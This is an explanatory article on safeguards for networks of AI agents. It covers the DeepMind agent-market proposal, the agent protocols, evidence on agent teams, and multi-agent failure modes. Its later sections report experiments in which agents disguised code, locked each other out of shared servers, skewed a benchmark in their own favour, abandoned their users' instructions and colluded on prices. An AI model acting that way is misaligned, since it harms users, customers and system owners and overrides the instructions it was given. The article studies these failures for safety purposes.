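# Safeguards for networks of AI agents: controlled markets, circuit breakers and collective oversight

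## The proposal to make networks of agents safe, and where it came from

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, without a person approving each step. Developers also run agents in groups, where one agent might gather data and another analyse it, and the agents may come from unrelated companies. Such a group is a collective if its members' actions depend on one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Safeguards for collectives are rules, technical controls and institutions that govern how agents interact. They supplement the older practice of making each model safe by itself.

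*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), released in December by five researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out a wide-ranging plan for such safeguards. They propose that agents trade services inside an agent market, a controlled digital environment with its own rules, records and emergency stops. The plan is a response to the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people can routinely do. The researchers argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network that has general capability although each member is a sub-AGI agent, one that lacks that generality on its own. They reason that specialised agents are cheaper for most tasks and can supply one another with the skills they lack.

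They illustrate the idea with a hypothetical and deliberately mundane example, the writing of a financial report. Agent A is an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. It sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C pulls revenue and net income out of the filings, Agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and Agent A writes the summary. None of the four could produce the analysis alone, so testing any one of them would not reveal that together they can analyse a company.

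### Aligning one model at a time

Most existing safety work is single-model alignment, which means training and testing one model so that it behaves as its developers and users intend. Training usually begins with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Constitutional AI reduces human labour by using an AI system to give the feedback, based on a written list of principles. Process supervision rewards sound intermediate steps as well as a correct final answer.

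Other methods apply after training. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and attack it to find weaknesses, which is known as red teaming. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can check that text for signs of bad intent, as well as screening the actions themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) argues that a monitor must recognise when it cannot tell whether an action is safe, and should then reject the action or flag it for review. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal computations represent, would give monitors more evidence, though Tomašev and colleagues judge that it cannot yet replace thorough tests of behaviour.

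All of this fits a world in which one institution builds AGI as a single system. Before release, that institution can measure the system's capabilities, study its behavior, fix the problems it finds and answer to a regulator. A network that grows out of many companies' agents has no single developer and no release date. In the financial example, monitoring Agent C's reasoning would show how it read a filing, but not how Agent A uses the numbers.

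A second, less obvious assumption is that a model deals with a person. Alignment training has mostly concerned such exchanges, whereas an agent in a market takes requests from other agents, some of them untrustworthy. Tomašev and colleagues expect the established methods to need adjusting for that setting, but still require every agent in their market to be aligned individually.

### How agents find tools and each other

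Agents in a network need a common way to connect, and two open standards now provide much of this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, links an AI application to outside tools and data. The owner of a database or calendar runs an MCP server that makes it available to any application with an MCP client. Its maintainers compare MCP to a USB-C port because one type of connector serves many devices. Their examples range from reading a user's calendar to designing an object and sending it to a 3D printer.

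The software kits for building on MCP passed 400 million downloads a month in mid-2026, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated builds fetch the same packages repeatedly. Anthropic's directory lists over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day through Claude.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents with other agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects: a card, a message, a task and an artifact. An agent publishes its card at a fixed web address, listing its identity and skills, where to reach it and how to log in. A second agent fetches the card and, if the listed skills suit the work, sends a message. For anything beyond a quick reply, the receiving agent opens a task with its own ID. The task may pause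 while the receiving agent waits for more input or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The task's output is the artifact. In one of Ghumare's examples, a planning agent hands a route-finding job to a vendor's agent that it has never dealt with.

An agent that accepts a job over A2A will often call tools over MCP to do it. The agent that delegated the job cannot see those calls, because A2A deliberately gives it no access to the other agent's tools, memory, underlying model or plan. This makes commercial sense, since companies can cooperate without exposing their systems, but it also means that the delegating side cannot perform any of the checks that make up single-model alignment. It has only a card, a task number and status updates. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed cards, which let a caller verify an agent's identity cryptographically,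 but a valid signature is no evidence that the agent behaves well.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over A2A in August 2026 and also hosts MCP, counts more than 150 organisations backing the protocol (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Huawei uses it between the assistant in its phone operating system and the agents inside individual apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it so that shopping agents and merchants' agents can handle product discovery, pricing and orders, with a separate protocol to authorise payment. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) adds that the large cloud providers have built support into their platforms. These accounts come from A2A's promoters and cover backers and integrations. They don't report how much work agents hand to other companies' agents or how long the resulting chains become, which matters most for collective risk.

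The field has not settled on two standards, either. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several rivals and additions, among them Agentic Resource Discovery, which authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched in the summer of 2026. She points out that whoever controls how services are found also influences which services are easy to find, or can be found at all. A discovery service would be a natural place to exclude bad agents, but it would also create a safety risk, because whoever ran it would hold a good deal of power over the network.

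Tomašev and colleagues consider such protocols critical to making patchwork AGI possible. They suggest that the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills.

### From AI services to patchwork AGI

The idea that general intelligence might belong to a system of many parts predates these protocols. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) contrasted it with the view then common in AI safety research, that a superintelligent machine would be a single rational agent pursuing a goal. Drexler, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, observed that companies were instead building services with bounded tasks, such as translation or speech recognition. Complex services combine simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. If AI can also automate AI research, then developing new services becomes a service too. Drexler called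 the end point "comprehensive AI services" and argued that a broad, extensible and integrated set of services would itself be general artificial intelligence, even if it contained no general-purpose agent.

The report sketches how this might work. It represents every task as a point in an abstract space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service covers a region of that space. To handle a request, the system locates the task and calls the nearest suitable service. If no service covers the task, the system passes it to a slower and more expensive service that trains a new one to do so. The system can therefore handle a wide range of tasks even if each service is narrow. A2A's cards permit a crude version of this matching, using written descriptions of skills instead of coordinates.

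Drexler saw this as largely good news. Engineers can test a stable product with a bounded task before they release it, and they can keep the systems that develop services separate from the services in use. He also thought collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems would be easy to avoid. But he warned that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and he called on others to research the conditions that would prevent them.

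In 2020 a different kind of group entered the discussion, the *collective AGI*, in which every member is already generally intelligent. Many members may be copies of one model, since anyone who had trained such a model would have good reason to run it many times. The collective was compared with a single AGI able to do the same amount of intellectual work, and which of the two would be safer remained an open question. People might find messages between members easier to read than the internal signals of one large system, at least if the members communicate in something like language and at a limited rate. Retraining the collective looks harder, because it is difficult to tell which member's conduct produced a good or bad result for the group. Members with different goals might pull against one another and make the whole less single-minded, or competition among them might push the whole towards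 harm. The comparison was useful because it treated the collective as having safety properties that its members' properties do not determine.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent and keep his idea of a system built from specialised parts. They share his concern with how the whole system behaves, but in their scenario the members need not be generally intelligent, and nobody has to intend to assemble them. A company that builds a modular AGI on purpose can in principle add safeguards as it goes, so they worry more about a network that becomes generally capable without anyone noticing. They also propose a list of controls, whereas Drexler asked for studies of the conditions for safety. The main control, the agent market, comes from an earlier paper on virtual agent economies, on which Tomašev was also first author.

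### The four layers

The list has 27 entries in four layers. One example from each gives an idea of the range.

| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules, prices and limits under which agents deal with one another | Circuit breaker: an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measured quantity, such as the rate of transactions, crosses a threshold |
| Baseline safety of each agent | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards, and hold them to those standards afterwards | A reliable way for authorised overseers to stop an agent from outside |
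| Monitoring and oversight | Detect new kinds of failure while the market is running | Analysis of the interaction graph, a map of which agents deal with which, how often and in what way, to find clusters that are growing into a capable core |
| Regulation | Supply outside authority and make someone answerable for harm | Insurance with premiums that rise with an agent's assessed risk |

Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. Tomašev and colleagues say the layers are robust enough together if their failures are largely uncorrelated, so that no single flaw defeats several of them at once.

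The layers are designed to depend on one another. An agent must meet the baseline safety requirements before it can enter the market. The monitoring systems use data generated by the market's protocols, and a court or insurer would need the same records to establish who caused a loss. Single-model alignment is one of six requirements on each agent in the second layer. The framework therefore keeps all of this older approach and adds most of its new mechanisms around it.

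The paper also argues that a multi-agent system may prove easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators of a market would deal with visible transactions between agents, whereas the developers of a single AGI have to align an opaque process inside one machine. The argument has some force where every transaction passes through the market, which is mostly not true of today's agent networks. Agents publish A2A cards on the open web and deal with one another directly. The proposed market would be separate from the open internet, register every participant's legal owner and send outside contact through controlled gateways. A2A standardises how agents hand over work, but has no fees for harmful behaviour and no market-wide halt. The closest existing component may be agentgateway, another Agentic AI Foundation project, which manages routing, policy and observability at the boundary between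 agent systems and the infrastructure they run on. An organisation can use it to control its own agents' traffic, but it gives no one authority over a network spanning many organisations.

*Distributional AGI Safety* is a proposal. Its authors ran no experiments and built no market, and they describe many of the measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice". They say the framework applies more to a large, integrated network of the future than to the agents now in use. As a first step, they recommend building and comparing several market designs on narrow, well-defined tasks, where a failure would be easier to contain.

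## How a group of agents could become generally capable

The patchwork hypothesis starts from the uneven skills of AI models. General intelligence would require perception, long-term memory, creativity and an understanding of other minds, among other things, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that no single model has come close to having them all. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. They add that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks, meaning that they succeeded less than half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person three hours.

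The three-hour figure is out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The exact number is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size could lower 27 hours to about 12, still well above three. METR's tasks are also self-contained. Its explanatory page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire, who knows much less about a project than the people already on it.

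AI models' skills are still uneven, though their weaknesses have changed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To make up for its members' weaknesses today, a network would have to provide good judgment more than the ability to work on long tasks.

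### Specialisation, delegation and cost

Turning a model into an agent tends to make it more specialized. Developers add scaffolding, a program that gives the model instructions and tools and controls the order of the steps. Scaffolding for one field builds in that field's knowledge and ways of reasoning, which sometimes makes the agent worse at other tasks. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore be good at different things, and one may have access to a database that the other lacks.

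Agents use these differences by delegating, as in the financial-report example. An agent passes a task to whichever agent does it best, and if none can do it, the agents split or reframe the task until each part suits one of them. The network also overcomes the limits of individual agents, such as the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Tomašev and colleagues think economics will also favour networks of specialised models. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. Their demand supports many specialists and software to route work among them. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, the researchers expect that specialised ones might still cost slightly less.

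Prices have since fallen. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matches the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, attributes the saving to a 20% cut in the price of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and to the model using fewer of them per task. Small specialised models can get cheaper too, so this doesn't refute the economic argument. But a specialist has to save its customer enough to pay for finding it, briefing it and checking its work, and a cheap general model leaves less to save.

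In this account, how fast the network grows depends on the cost of connecting agents. Tomašev and colleagues compare the spread of agents to that of electricity and information technology. Firms adopting those technologies first spent heavily on reorganising, which lowered their measured productivity for a while, and saw large gains only later. The network stays sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, it could grow dense faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

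However, the two main standards may have opposite effects on how much agents rely on each other. A2A lets an agent hire a specialist, while MCP lets a general agent use the specialist's tools directly. With MCP connections to a filings database and a code interpreter, Agent A might not need Agents B and D.

### What a handoff costs

Delegation helps only if the gain in skill outweighs what is lost when agents pass work to each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, compare one generalist agent that attempts the whole financial report with four specialists that each succeed at their own step nine times in ten.

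| | One generalist | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Find news and filings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Extract the figures | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Analyse the trends | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Write the summary | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All four steps | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| All four steps, with three handoffs at 0.95 | no handoffs | 0.56 |

The group still comes out ahead even if about a quarter of handoffs leave out something the next agent needs. If *h* is the probability that a handoff conveys everything needed, the group does better whenever 0.656 × *h*³ exceeds 0.243, which happens when *h* is above about 0.72.

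The group's advantage shrinks quickly as the generalist improves. If the generalist succeeds at every step with probability 0.85, it finishes 52% of reports, and each handoff must succeed with probability above 0.93 for the group to do better. Handoffs at 0.95 are still reliable enough, but the group's lead falls from 32 percentage points to four. Once the generalist matches the specialists at 0.9, even perfect handoffs can only produce a tie. For a chain of *n* steps, with a generalist that succeeds at each with probability *g* and specialists that succeed with probability *s*, the handoff reliability the group must exceed is (*g*/*s*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). On long chains, this threshold approaches *g*/*s*.

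This calculation assumes that success at each step and handoff is independent of success at the others, but real failures cluster. A generalist that misreads the request may fail at all four steps in one attempt. If its failures cluster this way, more of its other attempts succeed from start to finish than the multiplication suggests. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a later agent catches an earlier one's mistake, and it assumes that the orchestrator's instructions are perfectly clear and take no resources to produce.

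There is a theoretical reason to expect losses. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* a message that some agent writes from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. Put another way, a single agent could always write the message to itself and then decide exactly as the recipient would have, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the group's.

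The proof assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered text, so they may do better with another agent's short summary than with the original, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The inequality also applies only to messages derived from what the single agent already has. A specialist with its own database adds facts that were never in *C*, and the patchwork hypothesis depends heavily on such cases.

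### Specialists, copies and markets

Writing about groups of agents often conflates three different arrangements. Complementary specialists have different abilities or access, so the group can do things that no member can do alone. Copies of one strong model have the same abilities and mostly gain time and additional context windows by working together. In a market, agents with separate owners and goals buy and sell services without a common plan, and any general capability would have to arise through prices and contracts. Patchwork AGI would most naturally take the form of specialists or a market.

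The big agent teams of 2026 seem to consist mostly of copies of the same model. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) surveys the largest reported runs. OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Moonshot's Kimi Agent Swarm divides work among up to 300 sub-agents, and Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 agents running Claude Opus 5.5. The survey does not establish that every OpenAI agent ran on the same model, but it mentions no large team that combines different companies' agents. That may partly be because AI laboratories report on their own models, while a firm that combines agents from several suppliers has little reason to write a paper about it.

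Copies can still divide the labour. Zarov and colleagues built teams in which one "CEO" agent hires up to eight others, all with identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). An agent becomes a data engineer or a reviewer only through its instructions and the work it has seen so far. Assigning roles this way helps organise a job, but it can't supply a skill the model lacks. Copies also don't necessarily provide many independent opinions. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) introduces a way to estimate from a small pilot how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, and whether adding more would reach a hard limit.

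Experiments on mixed teams are scarcer and less encouraging. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried 13 teams of mixed models on a web-search test in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals gained two points, largely because of their stronger member. The models were general-purpose and varied in strength, though, so the trial did not test agents with complementary training or private data.

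### Teams against single agents

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, is the most careful comparison of architectures so far. It covers 260 configurations. On each of six sets of tasks, it tests up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working alone or in one of four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, agents work separately and a program combines their outputs. The others use an orchestrator, a debate among equals, or both. Tools, prompts and total computation stay the same, so the members of a team have to share the computation that a single agent would have to itself.

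On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with an orchestrator, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

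The financial result closely resembles the DeepMind paper's example and supports half of the argument, that dividing an analyst's work among agents can substantially improve performance. But the agents in each team came from one model family and differed mainly in their assignments, so the gain came from working in parallel and did not require complementary skills.

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. If that holds generally, teams will become less useful as models improve. In their regression, this effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. On the two sets they added later, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, although each test used just 20 tasks. They also report that teams whose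 agents worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, but this figure measures extra work caused by poor coordination, and the rate of failed tasks rose by only 10–30%.

Later studies broadly support the idea that much of a team's advantage comes from doing more computation. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same budget of reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that require using several facts in sequence. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which left no room for useful reasoning.

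Zarov and colleagues went further and trained a model specifically for teamwork, with one shared reward for the whole team. A team with eight hires beat the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. The team scored 39.0% on olympiad-level mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the model alone, but on a test of command-line work its score was lower, at 41.6% compared with 48.3%. When a single agent was made to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the team, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the team had been ahead. Eight agents that never communicated, with a ninth run to pick the best answer, came within a point of the team on average. The clear benefit of teamwork was speed, since the team took 48 minutes on a proof and the lone agent took 132.

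When a deadline matters more than cost, much larger groups keep improving. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) gave copies of GPT-5.6 six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access. Over the five hardest programs, the share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On pandoc, a document converter, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Total computation grew with the size of the team, and the researchers did not test one agent with an equally large budget and no deadline. The result therefore shows that a thousand copies can work together productively, but not how much the cooperation itself contributed.

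This also explains why estimates of the best team size vary so widely. Kim and colleagues hold total computation fixed and find that beyond three or four agents, each has too little left for its own reasoning, because the number of exchanges grows faster than the team. In *AgentFugue* (2026), where agents share a memory, quality per agent levels off at about five copies. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that token use per agent is lowest at around eight agents. None of these figures is an upper limit on the useful size of a group if somebody is willing to pay for a larger one.

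### Three experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of a more loosely structured group, in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. A separate agent judged which flaws were real and new. The group, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

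The raw comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group could search anywhere while the independent agents were confined to the core code. About half of the group's finds lay outside that code. Within it, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Unlike the independent agents, the group's members built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Yet the group, though much larger, found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. A fairer test would give independent agents the same total budget as the group and let them choose where to look.

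Agents building a game depend on each other's work far more than agents hunting for flaws do. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game, with prompts that let them form their own teams, prescribed the teams or put one agent in charge. The prompt made little difference, and every game was bad. The games didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling. Agents on two older models wrote hundreds of pieces of code that conflicted with one another and never made it into the finished game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely touching each other's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their work, but better coordination did not produce a better game. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste, which agents can't correct in each other if they all share it.

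The remaining experiment measures handoffs almost directly. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups running the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had the information they needed, but agents failed to mention it or gave way to the apparent consensus. Most of these groups would fall far short of the 0.93 required for each handoff in the calculation above, though a vote among four agents differs from a handoff between two.

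### Gradual or sudden emergence

Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways a network could become generally capable. Skills might accumulate slowly as developers add agents. Or a new orchestrator that is much better at splitting up tasks and finding the right agent for each part might suddenly combine the skills already in the network. Someone might introduce that orchestrator deliberately, or an automated process might. People could miss either change unless they were tracking what groups of agents can do together.

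An orchestrator may not be necessary, since the agents in *Agensh* worked without one. Each agent read the shared goal, announced which part it would take, did the work and merged it into a common store of code. In the team of 1,024, some agents took on integrating other agents' contributions. But the agents had a common goal and almost identical instructions, which strangers in an open market would lack. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that digital agents need less hierarchy than people, since one coordinator can talk to everyone. The evidence is mixed. As training went on, the CEO agents in *Avalon-M1* appointed more team leaders, whose share of hires in software projects rose from about 1% to 11%.

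A clever orchestrator may not be enough to make a network much more capable. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models under an orchestrator, teams with strong workers beat teams with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. When Zarov and colleagues put two other companies' models into their team structure, each model scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks than it did alone. Agents apparently have to be good at working together before better organisation can help much.

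A sudden change could instead come from improvements in the individual agents. When Anthropic tested models on scattered facts, Mythos 5 scored 85% and no other model scored above 36%. If many agents in a network ran on the same model, upgrading it could improve thousands of handoffs at once without any change to the network's design. The model's developer could at least test for this before release.

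### Groups that hire people

A group might also fill gaps in its abilities by paying people. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that counting such groups could make the idea trivial, since agents and people together can already do almost anything that people can. They still count the group as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs. For example, Agent A might pay an accountant to explain one unusual entry in a filing while it decides what the report should investigate and conclude. If an analyst commissions the report and directs the agents, however, the analyst is using them as a tool.

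The weaknesses that METR and Anthropic found make this important, because a group of agents might want to buy judgment and taste. Both are hard to buy in small pieces, though. Someone had to decide what would make the games enjoyable, and a person who decides that is directing the project. Physical errands are much easier to contract out, but they are also harder to contain, since a barrier around a computer network does not stop a person from acting outside it.

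### Whether one general model gets there first

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the most ambitious case for plural intelligence in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling the idea of a single godlike machine mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy produced institutions that held more knowledge than any one member. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Agents might take this further, since an agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give the copies different parts and recombine the results. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of these societies, sometimes directing many agents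 and sometimes working alongside them.

They also cite an experiment on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. As these models reason, they generate something like a debate between perspectives that question and check one another. Training that rewarded only correct answers was enough to produce this behavior, and the researchers who ran the experiment found that encouraging it improved accuracy on hard problems.

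This is good evidence that reasoning benefits from disagreement. But the disagreement took place inside one model, which suggests that a single system can have the benefits of a group without any handoffs between agents. The historical argument has a similar weakness. People had to pool their knowledge because nobody can learn every trade or copy what someone else knows, but developers can train one model on records from every trade.

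Those who expect a single general model to come first can cite most of the measurements above. METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and as a generalist improves, handoffs must work better to be worthwhile. One agent can also achieve much of a team's gain by working longer. General models are getting cheaper, and they can use specialists' tools directly through MCP. This evidence does not show that such a model already exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "far from substituting" for the company's own researchers and engineers.

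The case for a single model seems stronger on skill alone, but agents also differ in what they can access. A bank may let its own agent answer questions about an account while refusing to give its records to another company's model, however capable, and A2A supports this arrangement. Networks of different agents could therefore persist even as models improve, because better models would not remove these limits on access.

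Even with a general model, there would still be groups of agents, since its owner could run thousands of copies. Tomašev and colleagues accept that general systems may need similar governance if they interact. If the *Avalon-M1* result holds for stronger models, a tester could learn most of what a team of copies can do by giving one agent the whole team's token budget. This would not work for specialists from different companies, because no single agent has the skills and access of the whole network.

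## Why well-behaved agents can form a harmful group

An agent that passes every test of its own conduct can still contribute to harm when it interacts with other agents. For example, driving on either the left or the right is safe if everyone on the road does the same, but drivers who keep to different sides can crash. A property is compositional if a group has it whenever every member has it. Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that many safety properties are not compositional, citing cases such as the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

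*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI agents by what the agents want and whether they ought to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in ways that don't fit together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be made better for some of them without being made worse for the rest. Collusion happens when agents that are meant to compete or act independently cooperate in a way that harms someone else. All three can occur even when each agent does what its user asked.

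### Miscoordination, and agents that are too alike

Hammond and colleagues tested the driving example in an experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas copies without this training failed in two. When agents share a goal and have time to talk, one can announce its plan and the others can follow, since none of them gains by lying. The researchers therefore expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents communicate better, except where agents must decide in a split second or messages cost too much.

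Another problem is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In one trial that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly used the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, and they ran into similar failures although they could have warned one another.

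These coincidences did no harm, but large failures are more likely when agents decide alike. Suppose that each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a particular mistake. If they decide independently, an average of one agent will make it, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. If they always decide alike, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 make the mistake at once. Testing a single agent would show the same 1% error rate in both cases. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

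### Conflict over a shared resource

Similar agents can also get in each other's way. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests. An agent that asks more often gets ahead if the others hold back, but when they all do it, the traffic blocks everyone. Anthropic published these figures for one run and gave no average, so it is unclear how bad the problem usually is.

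The requests created an externality, a harm to others that the actor does not bear. Hammond and colleagues give a more ordinary example, an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This serves the user well but harms the restaurants and other diners. They also cite a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In such dilemmas, once one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more.

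### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In Anthropic's most elaborate test of conflict, three copies of one model shared a server. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language and four hours to do it. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to retaliate. They shut down each other's programs, took away each other's access and disguised their own code. Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behavior in real use.

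Each model went through 120 episodes. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to end it. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were either settled by force or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Agents that agreed to a truce often apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in.

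However, more capable models were not better in every respect. In some runs, agents on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 first won by locking the others out, then later restored access and agreed to a truce. A model that is better at carrying out plans can also carry out an attack sooner. The 98% figure is based on how episodes ended, so it includes some in which an agent had already locked the others out, which is what a server's owner would most want to prevent.

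A truce may also fail to give the users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language ran the program fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

### Collusion over prices

In a market, agents can do harm by cooperating when they should compete. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, bought at the same wholesale price, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. Customers in such a market should buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third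 round they had agreed on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed the channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Matching can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each have costs of 10 per sale and split 100 customers evenly at a price of 20, so each earns 500 per round. If one cuts its price to 19, it takes all the customers and earns 900 in that round. If the other then matches the cut, both earn 450 in every later round, and after eight of those rounds the first seller has lost the extra 400 it made. If the other matches within seconds, the first seller gains almost nothing from the cut.

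The evidence for collusion is weaker in this version of the experiment. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they were competing fiercely, so the evidence depends on how far prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report. The problem would also be harder to detect by testing one agent. A developer can check whether a model will agree to fix prices, but a model that matches a competitor's public price is doing what ordinary shopkeepers do.

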